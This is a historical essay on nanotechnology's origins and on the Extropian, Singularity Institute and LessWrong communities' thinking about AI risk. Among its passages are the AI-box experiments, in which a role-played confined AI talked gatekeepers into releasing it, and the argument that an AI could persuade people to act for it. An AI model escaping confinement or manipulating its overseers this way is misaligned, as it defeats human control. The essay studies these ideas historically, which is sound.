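Foresight also gave prizes named after the physicist Richard Feynman. The first, in 1993, went to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student who had modelled a molecular tool, and the second to Nadrian Seeman, a chemist who had built cubes and other shapes out of DNA. Because these prizes rewarded finished work, they don't show that the institute inspired it. In 1996 the institute offered $250,000 to the first team to build both a nanoscale robot arm and a nanoscale computer, but nobody had claimed the money twenty years later.

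People at these meetings had talked about AI since the first conference, according to the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*. The movement also had contact with people who worried about AI. When the institute started a blog in May 2000, the first post announced Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which discussed how to build a program that could rewrite its own source code. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Foresight Vision Talk* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro asked a Foresight audience that year to design the year 2030, assuming that both self-improving AI and productive nanotechnology would exist.

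Some of the institute's other connections put scientists off. Merkle was a director of Alcor, a cryonics organisation, and Drexler was one of its scientific advisers. In his speech at the 1998 conference, Drexler praised rudeness as a way to advance science and told the audience there was no controversy about who was right. He called the absence of cryonics from national health policy a "national disgrace". The audience listened politely. Smalley, who had attended two earlier Foresight conferences, said Drexler's books had had a tremendous effect on the field but that Drexler himself was now "almost a bystander".

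### Did Feynman or Drexler move the scientists?

Drexler presented his work as the continuation of Feynman's 1959 talk "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", which was about arranging matter atom by atom. Many people credit the talk with starting nanotechnology, a claim Toumey (2005) checked in *Apostolic Succession*.

Toumey, an anthropologist, chose three breakthroughs. In 1980 Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer of IBM applied for a patent on the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image single atoms. Binnig and two colleagues invented the atomic force microscope in 1986. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer, also at IBM, reported spelling out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Toumey searched scientific journals up to November 2004 for citations of Feynman's talk and of Drexler's first paper on the subject, from 1981. He also wrote to the scientists to ask what had influenced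 them.

| | Feynman's 1959 talk | Drexler's 1981 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Citations before 1980 | 7 | not yet published |
| Citations in the first 13 years of Drexler's paper | 63 | 56 |
| First year with ten or more citations | 1992 | 2001 |
| Share of citing articles that also cite the other man | 9.2% | 24% |

Toumey's percentages imply totals of roughly 340 articles citing Feynman and 130 citing Drexler. Most of the Feynman citations therefore came after the breakthroughs.

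Binnig, Rohrer, Eigler and Calvin Quate, who had helped with the atomic force microscope, all replied that Feynman had not influenced their work. Rohrer wrote that he and Binnig had not heard of the talk until their microscope was widely accepted. Eigler had read it long before he moved his atoms, but he did not think it had affected the technical side of his work. Four other well-known researchers gave similar answers.

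Rohrer and Eigler were more critical of Drexler. Rohrer said he knew of nobody doing respectable work in the field whom Drexler had influenced. Eigler wrote that every practising scientist he knew thought Drexler's contributions "wrong at best, dangerous at worse".

One exception was Smalley, who acknowledged that *Engines of Creation* had made him take an active interest in nanotechnology and had once given copies of Drexler's books to influential people at his university. Toumey adds that this interest eventually led to Smalley's Nobel Prize, but that cannot be right, because the prize was for the 1985 discovery of fullerenes, a form of carbon, a year before *Engines of Creation* appeared.

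The protein designer Carl Pabo told Toumey that Drexler's 1981 paper was "a key source" of his motivation for first thinking about protein design. Pabo's own 1983 article in *Nature* followed Drexler's suggestions closely. Drexler then cited that article as a sign of progress in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where readers could easily have mistaken it for independent support.

Toumey's method probably understates Drexler's influence. The first microscope came before Drexler's 1981 paper, so the paper could not have influenced it. All three breakthroughs are in instruments, although Drexler had told Toumey to look at protein engineering. The citation search covered the 1981 paper but not Drexler's popular book, and scientists rarely cite the popular books that got them interested in a subject. Some of the letter writers also had reasons to distance themselves from Drexler. Stan Williams of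 Hewlett-Packard had named his team "Quantum Science Research" to avoid the negative associations of the word "nanotechnology".

But better data would probably not show that either man founded the laboratory field. The patents for the two microscopes do not cite Feynman, and the inventors' recollections agree with the low counts. Toumey concluded that nanotechnology began independently of Feynman's talk and that people rediscovered the talk later, largely because Drexler championed it. On this evidence, Drexler did much to build Feynman's reputation as a founder.

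### Joy's article and the federal programme

In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, in a speech at Caltech that paid tribute to Feynman. Three months later *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy feared self-replicating nanobots, intelligent robots and engineered organisms, and suggested giving up some kinds of research. The article came at an awkward time for scientists who had just won public money under the name "nanotechnology".

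According to Drexler, the programme's leaders worried that the public would come to fear nanotechnology, so they tried to discredit Joy by declaring molecular manufacturing impossible. That worry may explain some of their vehemence, but not their technical objections, because chemists had raised similar ones with Garfinkel in 1990, long before the programme existed. One MIT chemist had told him that molecules vibrate and bend, and so would not behave like the rigid parts in Drexler's drawings.

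Drexler had meanwhile abandoned the idea of swarms of free-roaming replicators, which had frightened Joy. He and his colleagues had worked out that these would be an inefficient way to manufacture things, and they now proposed a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper explaining that manufacturing did not require runaway replicators. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented the paper as an answer to an "overactive fear" that had by then circulated for eighteen years. The Foresight Institute has since admitted that the grey goo scenario was a major reason many scientists did not take Drexler seriously.

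The federal programme spent billions of dollars on other kinds of nanoscale research. In the Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, Drexler's supporters complained that none of the two dozen presentations at the programme's 2003 conference discussed molecular manufacturing, and that the government had allocated no money directly to it. They had an interest in complaining, but their account is plausible because the programme's leaders thought molecular manufacturing was impossible and so had little reason to fund it.

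Congress put the programme into law with the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President Bush signed in December 2003. Peterson had testified before the House Science Committee that April. The Act called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules join up by themselves when they collide, whereas Drexler wanted machines to put them in place. A writer in The New Atlantis claimed in 2004 that politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's version of nanotechnology; if they did, he helped to raise money that went to other people.

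### Drexler against Smalley

Smalley made his main case in *Scientific American* in September 2001. Several atoms take part in any chemical reaction, and he argued that an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each one. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so there would not be enough room for them. They would also stick to whatever they held. Garfinkel had raised a version of the sticking problem in 1990, writing that a robot arm could probably pick up a single atom but would need a lot of energy to let go of it.

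Drexler answered in an open letter, published on the Foresight Institute website in April 2003, that he had never proposed such fingers. An enzyme holds molecules in the right position, where they react through their ordinary chemistry, without gripping every atom separately. An assembler would work similarly, with a programmed arm to position the molecules. This is a good reply, since enzymes could not exist either if precise chemistry required a finger for every atom.

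*Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the final exchange on 1 December 2003. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but he argued that it would need a liquid to work in. For known enzymes that liquid is water, and he thought chemistry in water could not produce much beyond the "meat and bone of biology". This was a better objection than his earlier one about fingers, because it addressed the gap between what cells do and what assemblers would have to do.

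Foresight replied that Smalley's knowledge of enzymes was 19 years out of date. In 1984 the chemists A. Zaks and A. M. Klibanov had reported that many enzymes work in organic solvents without water, and some can act on vapours. The institute also cited calculations that Merkle and S. P. Walch had published in 1998. In their design, a tool presses a reactive carbon fragment onto a diamond surface, twists by 90 degrees to break one bond, and pulls away to break another.

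Smalley was therefore wrong about water. But an enzyme in a solvent performs only its own few reactions, and a calculation about one reaction falls far short of showing that a machine could perform almost any. Neither man had an experiment that could settle the matter. Smalley gave good reasons to think that an assembler would be very hard to build, but did not show that it was impossible. Kurzweil (2003) took Drexler's side in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, and predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide effective tools against poverty, pollution and disease. As of October 2026, nobody has built an assembler.

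In the exchange, Smalley compared chemical reactions to boys and girls falling in love. It ended in bad temper, with Smalley accusing Drexler of having "scared our children".

Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that the magazines did much to shape the dispute. They use the term "para-scientific" media for publications that have close ties to research journals but also seek a wider readership. Drexler and Smalley were both doing boundary work, trying to settle what counted as nanotechnology and who could speak for it. Kaplan and Radin found that editors and writers did boundary work too, by recruiting the two men to represent opposite positions and so reducing a complicated set of uncertainties to a choice between two views. This attracted readers and influenced policy and research agendas.

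The coverage fits this account. Rudy Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced the exchange as a "Point-Counterpoint" in which two of the field's biggest advocates "square off". On the same day, Nanobot's *Clash of the Nanotech Titans* (2003) likened it to the disputes of the ancient Greeks. *Whole Earth Review* had used nearly the same format in 1990, when it printed Garfinkel's critique, Drexler's rebuttal, Garfinkel's response and a second rebuttal. In 1999, *MIT Technology Review* wrote of "culture wars" at a conference, though its reporter saw little mudslinging there.

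The chemists' doubts were real, but the magazines' readers learned more about whether assemblers were possible at all than about which reactions a positioned tool could perform and how often it would fail. Researchers could have made progress on these narrower questions without agreeing about the future of civilisation.

### What Drexler changed

Drexler's clearest success was popularizing the word "nanotechnology". In 1990 he claimed to have introduced it into general use, and even people who disliked him ended up supporting the claim. Williams had avoided the word when he founded his team, but he told Toumey that scientists eventually had to adopt it because the public already had.

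The book also interested people in the subject, including James Von Ehr, a software entrepreneur who helped fund Foresight's largest prize and founded Zyvex, a company that set out to build an assembler. Rick Danheiser, an MIT chemist who had found impossible structures in Drexler's drawings, told Garfinkel in 1990 that the enthusiasts were nevertheless doing "a great service", because they made chemistry look glamorous to high-school students. That is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured how many of those students became chemists.

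Most government-funded nanotechnology research did not come from Drexler's ideas, and he has agreed with his critics about this. He wrote to Toumey that he would never suggest his studies had inspired the bulk of what people now call nanotechnology. In his view, it continued older work in chemistry, materials science and microscopy, which had taken over the name and some of the excitement. Drexler mentions in *About the Author* that several US national laboratories later backed a technology roadmap he led for the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation. According to the EA Forum, he later turned to the risks of AI and became a senior research fellow at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

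## Mailing lists, the Singularity Institute and LessWrong

Yudkowsky recalled coming across the singularity on page 47 of *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection of Vinge's stories, where he read that extrapolation breaks down once people create intelligences greater than their own. He later wrote that he knew at that moment how he would spend the rest of his life. He was a teenager who never went to college, and in the mid-1990s he found other readers of Vinge and Drexler on the Extropians' e-mail list.

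### The Extropians

Max More and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the journal *Extropy* in 1988. They meant the title as the opposite of entropy. An Extropy Institute followed. On the Extropian mailing list, which opened in 1991, people discussed AI alongside cryonics, nanotechnology and "uploading", or copying a person's mind into a computer.

Many of them already knew each other. Hanson had moved to California in 1984, met Drexler there and read an early draft of *Engines of Creation*. He joined the list when it opened, as did many people from Project Xanadu, an early attempt to build a worldwide hypertext system. Bostrom joined in 1995.

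Most of the leading Extropians were libertarians. More's statement of principles included "spontaneous order", the free-market idea that people can coordinate without a central planner. Alexander Chislenko, another member, described his ideal future as a free-market society of minds whose goals nobody coordinates by force. These politics probably narrowed the remedies members took seriously. When Yudkowsky first accepted that AI might be dangerous, he kept repeating the usual arguments against government control of technology and looked for the solution in the machine's design.

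### The discussion of September 1998

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's 1993 essay. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and the argument moved to the Extropians list. The posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) are a good sample of the list's discussions, which often went off topic.

Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on encryption software, examined the analogy that superhuman minds will be to people as people are to insects, which suggests that people could not understand them. (Vinge's own analogy used goldfish.) Finney pointed out that insects predict people rather well in the ways that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, and lice and cockroaches have long lived off humans. People might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman minds without following their thoughts. Finney agreed more with Vinge about speed. He expected the total power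 of computers to overtake that of human brains within a few decades, and thought the ability to solve problems might grow with it.

Hanson doubted this. He argued that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that the recent explosion in computer speed had not done much for economic growth. He calculated that even on Finney's assumptions, the economy would double about every two years. That would be far faster than any economy has ever grown, but too slow for a transformation in a month or two.

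Yudkowsky had published the most explicit calculation, in his essay *Staring into the Singularity*. He supposed that human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that around 2035 computers become as capable as people and take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and computing power becomes infinite after four years.

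Hanson objected that this assumes doubling the computing power devoted to research will halve the time to the next doubling. The human population had tripled since 1930 without any such effect on hardware, and no one would expect doubling the number of hardware researchers next year to halve the doubling time. If each doubling instead took only 10% less time than the one before, the four years would become twenty. If every doubling took the same time, growth would stay exponential and never reach infinity.

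Damien Sullivan, another member, made perhaps the best short objection in the exchange. He argued that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, so the feedback loop that Yudkowsky placed in 2035 was running in 1998. That loop had produced exponential growth, and Sullivan saw no reason why removing the last human step should make growth explosive.

Yudkowsky answered within hours that he had meant the calculation as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He considered it pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. With computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could produce a superhuman intelligence within five years, and the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He had only an amateur's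 grasp of nanotechnology, so he relied on Drexler for the fast manufacturing this required. He added that he could reassure Drexler about the software if Drexler was worried about it. The forecast depended on both men's expertise and would fail if either of them was wrong.

Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He distinguished a hard (sudden) takeoff from a soft (gradual) one. When asked to bet, he ranked a very hard takeoff through finely distributed computer systems first. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. He tied two scenarios for third, the amplification of human intelligence and "Metaman", a gradual merging of people and machines into a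 kind of global organism.

Hanson then gave up trying to focus the discussion on one person's precise claim. He now thought Vinge meant little more than that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which each man sees the singularity in terms of his own profession. The economist sees a fast but knowable revolution, the nanotechnologist sees control over matter, and the programmer sees intelligence.

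Some of the objections had an effect. Vinge's "less understandable" is much weaker than the "opaque wall" of 1993 and accommodates much of what Finney and Hanson had said, although Vinge reported that he had been moving towards a more moderate view for five or ten years. Yudkowsky stopped defending his calculation as a forecast. More's objection had the most traceable effect. He had no doubt that somebody would eventually build human-level AI, but he saw no reason why it should quickly become much more than human, given that human-level minds had not managed to improve themselves. Yudkowsky thought More underestimated how different an AI would be from a person, and he began a long paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, to explain why.

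### Founding the institute

Yudkowsky finished a second version of the paper in May 2000, in time for a gathering of the Foresight Institute, part of Drexler's movement. There he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel discussed starting what became the first institute for Friendly AI. The three founded it as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

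Yudkowsky had not started out wanting to make AI safe. In his comment on Vinge's essay, he had written that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not humanity, and that "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them". He reasoned that if moral questions have true answers, a superintelligence would be better than people at finding them, and if they don't, nothing of real value would be lost. He therefore proposed an AI with no fixed goals, which would pursue greater intelligence as a step towards discovering what was worth doing. He wanted it as soon as possible, and his T-shirts read "Singularity 2005".

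He also started a mailing list, SL4, whose first message dates from 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale of how radical a future a person can contemplate calmly. Subscribers were supposed to already find superintelligence believable, so they did not have to argue the basics every week, but people who rejected the basics had little reason to join.

The list's best-known experiments tested Vinge's thought experiment about the prisoner who talks his way out. Yudkowsky played a confined AI in a text conversation, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who had to keep it locked up. Timelines records games in March 2002, July 2002 and August 2005, and the gatekeeper released the AI every time. Yudkowsky later reported that he had lost two further games. The results suggest that a person can't be relied on to keep an AI confined. But the players kept the conversations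 secret, so nobody else could see which arguments had worked.

### *Creating Friendly AI*

On its tax form for 2000, the institute said its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". This wording may date from shortly after the founding, because a charity completes that form after the year it covers. In September 2000 Yudkowsky marked large parts of his earlier plan for reaching the singularity as obsolete. In June 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length account of what "Friendly" meant. It set out the design features that a benevolent AI would need and warned against assuming that such an AI would have a human psychology.

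He wanted to put Friendliness at the top of the AI's goal system, rather than restrain a hostile machine with rules. The AI would value every other goal only as a means to Friendliness, so if it collected computers because they helped people, it would have no reason to continue once they stopped helping.

A harder problem is that programmers make mistakes when they describe what they want. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should treat their description as evidence about the goal, not as the goal itself. If a programmer typed something absurd, the AI should conclude that the programmer had probably made an error. It should also be able to identify mistakes in its own code by considering what the people who wrote it had been trying to do. An AI like this would welcome correction, whereas one that took its first instructions as final would have a reason to resist it.

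The central gap in the proposal is that it doesn't specify what the AI should treat statements as evidence of. They could be evidence of what the programmers want at the moment, what they would want on reflection, or what is really good, and these may differ. Yudkowsky also had no working system to test any of this on, and his readers couldn't tell whether the architecture he described could run. The institute announced its own programming language, Flare, in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003.

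### When did Yudkowsky come to see AI as dangerous by default?

In 2001 Yudkowsky still treated Friendly AI as a precaution. He thought a superintelligence might well discover morality by itself, but that it would be prudent to have a design in case it did not. He later came to believe that an AI would destroy humanity unless someone had solved the problem of its goals.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, dated the break in his thinking to after *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a paper whose draft he had announced on SL4 on 7 April 2002. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether his AI design was too close to a human mind, and Yudkowsky replied that people could not build a completely alien one. Some time later, he was writing a science fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any thought behind them. He saw that this effect, human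 intelligence and natural selection all narrow the future to a small range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

The change of vocabulary mattered to the argument because people who hear that a machine has "goals" tend to picture someone who might reconsider and choose better ones, which nobody expects of a physical effect. Yudkowsky now concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for nothing, turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

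He admitted that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the year, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. Judging from the texts, the most likely date is late 2002 or 2003. If he was right that the break followed the draft, it came after April 2002. He wrote that he had missed the flaw for "six damned years", which gives about 2003 if counted from the 1997 design. By May 2004 he was using the new vocabulary in print. One commenter remembered the change as coming about a year earlier, and connected it with his relief when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared. He may have been remembering the first step, when Yudkowsky accepted that AI could be dangerous at all.

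Yudkowsky could have taken the idea from the 1998 debate without writing a story. Bostrom had written, on the same web page as Yudkowsky's own comment, that there was nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches. He had also warned that intelligence would not by itself make such a machine revolt and choose something worthier. Yudkowsky took about four or five years to accept this, so seeing an argument, even in a discussion one cares about, is not enough to show influence.

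Bostrom and the later Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could have almost any goal. In 1998, Bostrom had supposed that it would have its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake. The argument that superintelligence is dangerous by default also requires that a serious mistake be the normal result, because human values are hard to specify and a powerful optimizer will exploit whatever the specification leaves out. This is plausible, and *With Folded Hands* had dramatised it in 1947, but it is a claim about engineering that does not follow from the concept of an optimization process.

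A reader called Roko raised a different doubt under the 2008 post, arguing that minds need not be optimizers of the kind Yudkowsky described, which rank every outcome and pick the action that scores best. He warned of "the lure of a simple formalism". Yudkowsky answered that he did not think people were such optimizers either, but that the insight still held. Burden and colleagues treat modelling AI as an agent that maximises expected value as a mark of the field's second era. The model let people identify many possible failures before any comparable system existed. How far those failures apply to a given machine depends on how closely it resembles the model.

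In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the practical lesson was that nature can answer a good argument with "So what?" and kill you anyway. He had wanted to begin programming as soon as the institute had enough money, but now thought the theory had to come first.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

*Creating Friendly AI* lacked an account of what the AI should aim at. Yudkowsky (2004) offered one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presenting it as an update to the part of the theory that describes the objective. He warned that it would be more accurate to speak of a "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" than of an artificial intelligence.

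Suppose someone wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should hand over box B, because the person would have asked for it with better information. Yudkowsky extended this principle to humanity and called the result coherent extrapolated volition. He proposed that an AI should extrapolate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up closer together and were more like the people they wished to be. It should act only where those extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that they agree.

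The proposal has advantages over a list of rules because the programmers do not have to impose their own morality and do not make the morality of 2004 permanent. A machine built to enforce the values of an earlier century, for example, might still be defending slavery today.

The proposal left much open, however. Yudkowsky gave no procedure for calculating what a person would want after such changes, and the answer may depend on their order. Someone who learns more history and then meets more people might end up with different wishes than if they had done the reverse. Philosophers had found similar problems in theories, debated since the 1950s, that define the good as what an ideally informed observer would approve. It is also unclear how much would remain after the AI discarded every wish on which people conflict. Even with a description of the right objective, an engineer would still need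 a way to make a self-modifying program keep it. Yudkowsky himself thought the text provisional, joking that it would be current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. He then added that the insight had taken two days.

The institute's statements of purpose, as Timelines records them, show the same retreat from building an AI towards understanding how one could be safe:

| Period | Stated purpose, in summary |
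|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, self-modifying general AI, and foster a community of researchers |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build one only "as necessary" |

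In 2008 the Singularity Institute helped found OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, under Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research. This seems inconsistent with Yudkowsky's view that such a machine would be lethal without a theory of its goals. Goertzel stepped down in 2010, after the institute had shifted its focus. At the end of 2012 the institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A few months later it announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematics.

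### Sudden or gradual takeoff

Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily. In November and December 2008 they used it to resume their argument from ten years earlier. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so fast that one project overtakes the rest of the world.

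Yudkowsky's strongest argument drew on human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees diverged a few million years ago, and natural selection continued at its usual slow pace. The human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet only humans build cities, so modest changes in brain design brought enormous gains in ability. Humans have never been able to redesign their own brains, but an AI could, and each improvement would then help produce the next. He compared this to a pile of uranium. If each fission causes on average slightly less than one further fission, the reaction dies out, and if it causes slightly more, the reaction grows until something stops it. Someone who had long watched reactions die out would have little warning of one that kept growing.

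Hanson replied that progress has nearly always come from many small improvements, which different people make and then copy, buy or steal from one another. He asked readers to imagine a company that claims to have found tools for improving its own tools and plans to work in secret until it can take over the economy. He argued that a sensible investor would turn it down, because firms have always used tools to make better tools, and none has improved so fast that the rest couldn't keep up. He added that an AI would also need a vast store of particular knowledge, which no single clever design supplies.

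Hanson also expected dramatic change. He thought that copies of human minds running on computers might one day make the economy double within weeks, but he denied that the gains would go to one small team. The main disagreement was over how concentrated the growth would be. If one project can outrun everyone, almost everything depends on the goals its programmers give the machine, whereas laws, property and competition will continue to matter if many projects advance together and trade with each other.

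Each man had a good answer to the other's best evidence. Hanson had argued in 1998 that people pulled ahead of other animals because language let innovations spread, which makes the human case an example of sharing rather than of one brain improving itself. The answer to Hanson's evidence was that every economy in his record consisted of human minds with roughly the same design, so the record contains no test of a mind that can change its own design. They finished without agreeing, and in 2008 neither had a self-improving system to measure. Their disagreement depended on whether the important improvements in AI are few and large or many and small, and on how quickly rivals can copy them.

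### LessWrong and the price of publishing online

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. His daily posts on *Overcoming Bias*, which readers call the Sequences, became in effect that book. They covered probability, common errors of reasoning, language, quantum mechanics and ethics. In February 2009 he used them to start LessWrong, a site on which anyone could post. He emphasized reasoning because he had by then come to believe that if humanity gets only one attempt at a superintelligence, people cannot learn by trial and error and have to think correctly in advance.

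The plan brought in recruits. In 2009 the institute called LessWrong "a key venue" for finding people, and many participants in its Visiting Fellows Program had first heard of it there. Salamon, whose papers date from the same years, became one of the institute's researchers. Contributors to the site also did some original work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Yudkowsky and others examined cases in which someone can predict an agent's choice by running a copy of its reasoning, which would be ordinary if the agent were a computer program.

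Online publication was much faster than print. Gilliam could question the *Levels of Organization* draft soon after it appeared in 2002, but the book Yudkowsky had written it for did not come out until 2007. By then, he had abandoned part of the view expressed in the draft. Two chapters he wrote in 2005 for a volume co-edited by Bostrom were not published until 2008. A journal would also probably not have printed the whole 2008 debate, with its dozens of replies and changes of direction.

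But comments from readers are a poor substitute for review by specialists. In 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that some of the world's most advanced work in decision theory was happening on a mailing list that had grown out of LessWrong. A reader objected that this was "in many senses false", and Muehlhauser quickly and publicly changed "advanced" to "interesting". The correction came from inside the community, however, and an academic decision theorist would have been better placed to judge the claim. Muehlhauser also reported that the institute had more peer-reviewed publications due in 2012 than it had produced from 2001 to 2011. Some of the earlier lack of publications was deliberate. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had withheld most of their technical work from 2005 to 2007, partly for fear of speeding up dangerous AI, so outsiders could not check it.

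Outsiders also had trouble finding the public material or knowing how to classify it. The site that held the Extropians' archive blocked search engines, so its 1998 posts did not turn up in a Google search until Wei Dai, a programmer and former Extropian, put up a copy in 2012. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a science journalist recalled that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil, an understandable error given the institute's name. Within the community, the danger was too much deference to Yudkowsky. One LessWrong reader reported that a plain career summary had reduced his hero worship of Yudkowsky by 20 to 40%.

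These communities were never completely isolated. In December 2009, the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky, so students could now learn of the idea without knowing about the mailing lists.

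## Anna Salamon's research and training work

Anna Salamon, a former NASA researcher according to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), worked at the Singularity Institute on forecasting and on the case for a sudden intelligence explosion, and later on teaching people to reason. In 2008, she and several colleagues there built a web tool that asked users how likely they thought each step in a forecast was. This made it harder to give a forecast like Yudkowsky's in 1998, when he claimed that, with enough hardware and money, he could produce a superhuman intelligence within five years. Nearly all of Salamon's papers from these years have co-authors, so it is often impossible to tell which ideas were hers.

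### The Uncertain Future

Salamon was one of seven developers of the Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future* project, credited second after Steve Rayhawk. They did most of the work in the summer of 2008, and five of them presented the project at a conference in Spain the following July. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) criticized the best-known futurists for each concentrating on a single scenario. Kurzweil, for example, had given ranges of dates without saying how probable they were. Psychologists had found that even experts trust a specific scenario too much when it is easy to picture. Extrapolating a trend is unreliable for a different reason: the conditions behind the trend may change.

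The tool split the question of when human-level AI would arrive into smaller questions. The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* lists four: whether such an AI is possible, how long it would take if nothing unusual happened, how a nuclear war or other catastrophe would affect research, and how much "brain-boosting" methods might speed research up. Users entered a range of probabilities for each input, such as the year Moore's law (the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years) would end. They could look up experts' estimates on unfamiliar subjects. Two people who disagreed about AI could also use the tool to find which input they disagreed on.

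The simplest part of the model dealt with AI made by copying the human brain in software. *A5 Math* explains that the tool multiplied three probabilities for each year: that AI is possible in principle, that the best-funded project can afford enough hardware, and that scientists know enough about the brain.

An example with invented inputs and simplified assumptions about hardware shows how this affects a forecast. Suppose a futurist in 2009 thinks that human-level AI is possible and needs 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. She expects the richest project to be able to afford that much computing power in 2030 and ten times as much in 2040, and she expects scientists to understand the brain well enough in 2040. In her single scenario, AI arrives in 2040.

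Now suppose she admits her uncertainty. She gives a 90% chance that AI is possible. The hardware requirement could easily be a hundred times higher or lower than her guess, and the hardware the project can afford could be ten times higher or lower. In powers of ten, these are standard deviations of 2 and 1, which combine to √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24. In 2040 the project's expected hardware is one power of ten above the expected requirement, or 0.45 standard deviations, which gives a 67% chance that the hardware is enough. She thinks there is a 50% chance that scientists will know enough about the brain by 2040, and about a two-thirds chance that they will get there between 2024 and 2060. The probability of AI by 2040 is then 0.9 × 0.67 × 0.5, or 30%.

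If affordable hardware keeps growing tenfold each decade, the other years come out as follows:

| By | Enough hardware | Enough knowledge of the brain | AI exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| 2040 | 67% | 50% | 30% |
| 2050 | 81% | 70% | 51% |
| 2060 | 91% | 84% | 69% |
| 2070 | 96% | 92% | 80% |

She used her best guess at every step, but there is only a 30% chance that AI arrives by 2040, the date in her story. The chance does not reach one half until about 2050. There is a one-in-eight chance that AI arrives by 2030 and a one-in-five chance that it has not arrived by 2070. Someone who heard only "2040" would not prepare for either possibility. Rayhawk and colleagues reported that many users found their main scenario accounted for less than half of the total probability.

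The main flaw in this method is that it treats the inputs as independent, which The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* admitted. If a working copy of the brain has to include every neuron, it will need more hardware and more neuroscience than a coarse copy would. In the example, if the two conditions depended on each other as closely as possible, the chance of AI by 2040 would be 45%, not 30%. Multiplication also lowers the result with every extra condition, so a user who forgets that the conditions tend to hold together will get too low a number.

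Rayhawk and colleagues also warned that people's guesses drift towards any number they have just seen, including the tool's default values. This makes it less clear that they were right to count the experts' estimates shown beside the entry box as an advantage. They reported no test of whether people forecast better after using the tool. Their best argument for it was the more modest one that if the answer built up from the pieces differs wildly from a person's overall impression, at least one of the two is wrong, and it is worth finding out which.

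### The 2009 talk

In October 2009 Salamon opened the institute's Singularity Summit with a talk called *Shaping the intelligence explosion*. Wood (2009) published a summary under the same title that day, and a rough transcript also survives. Salamon claimed that intelligence can radically transform the world, that an intelligence explosion may be sudden, that an uncontrolled one would kill people and destroy practically everything they care about, and that a controlled one could save them. She did not rely on Moore's law or on any date.

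Salamon compared intelligence to a lever. An AI that could only control the pixels on a screen might persuade people to take physical actions for it. She also argued that humans are probably near the bottom of the range of general intelligence, because evolution made people steadily smarter until they could build a culture, and culture then changed too quickly for evolution to take them further. This is a good reason to think that much smarter minds are possible, but it does not show how hard they are to build.

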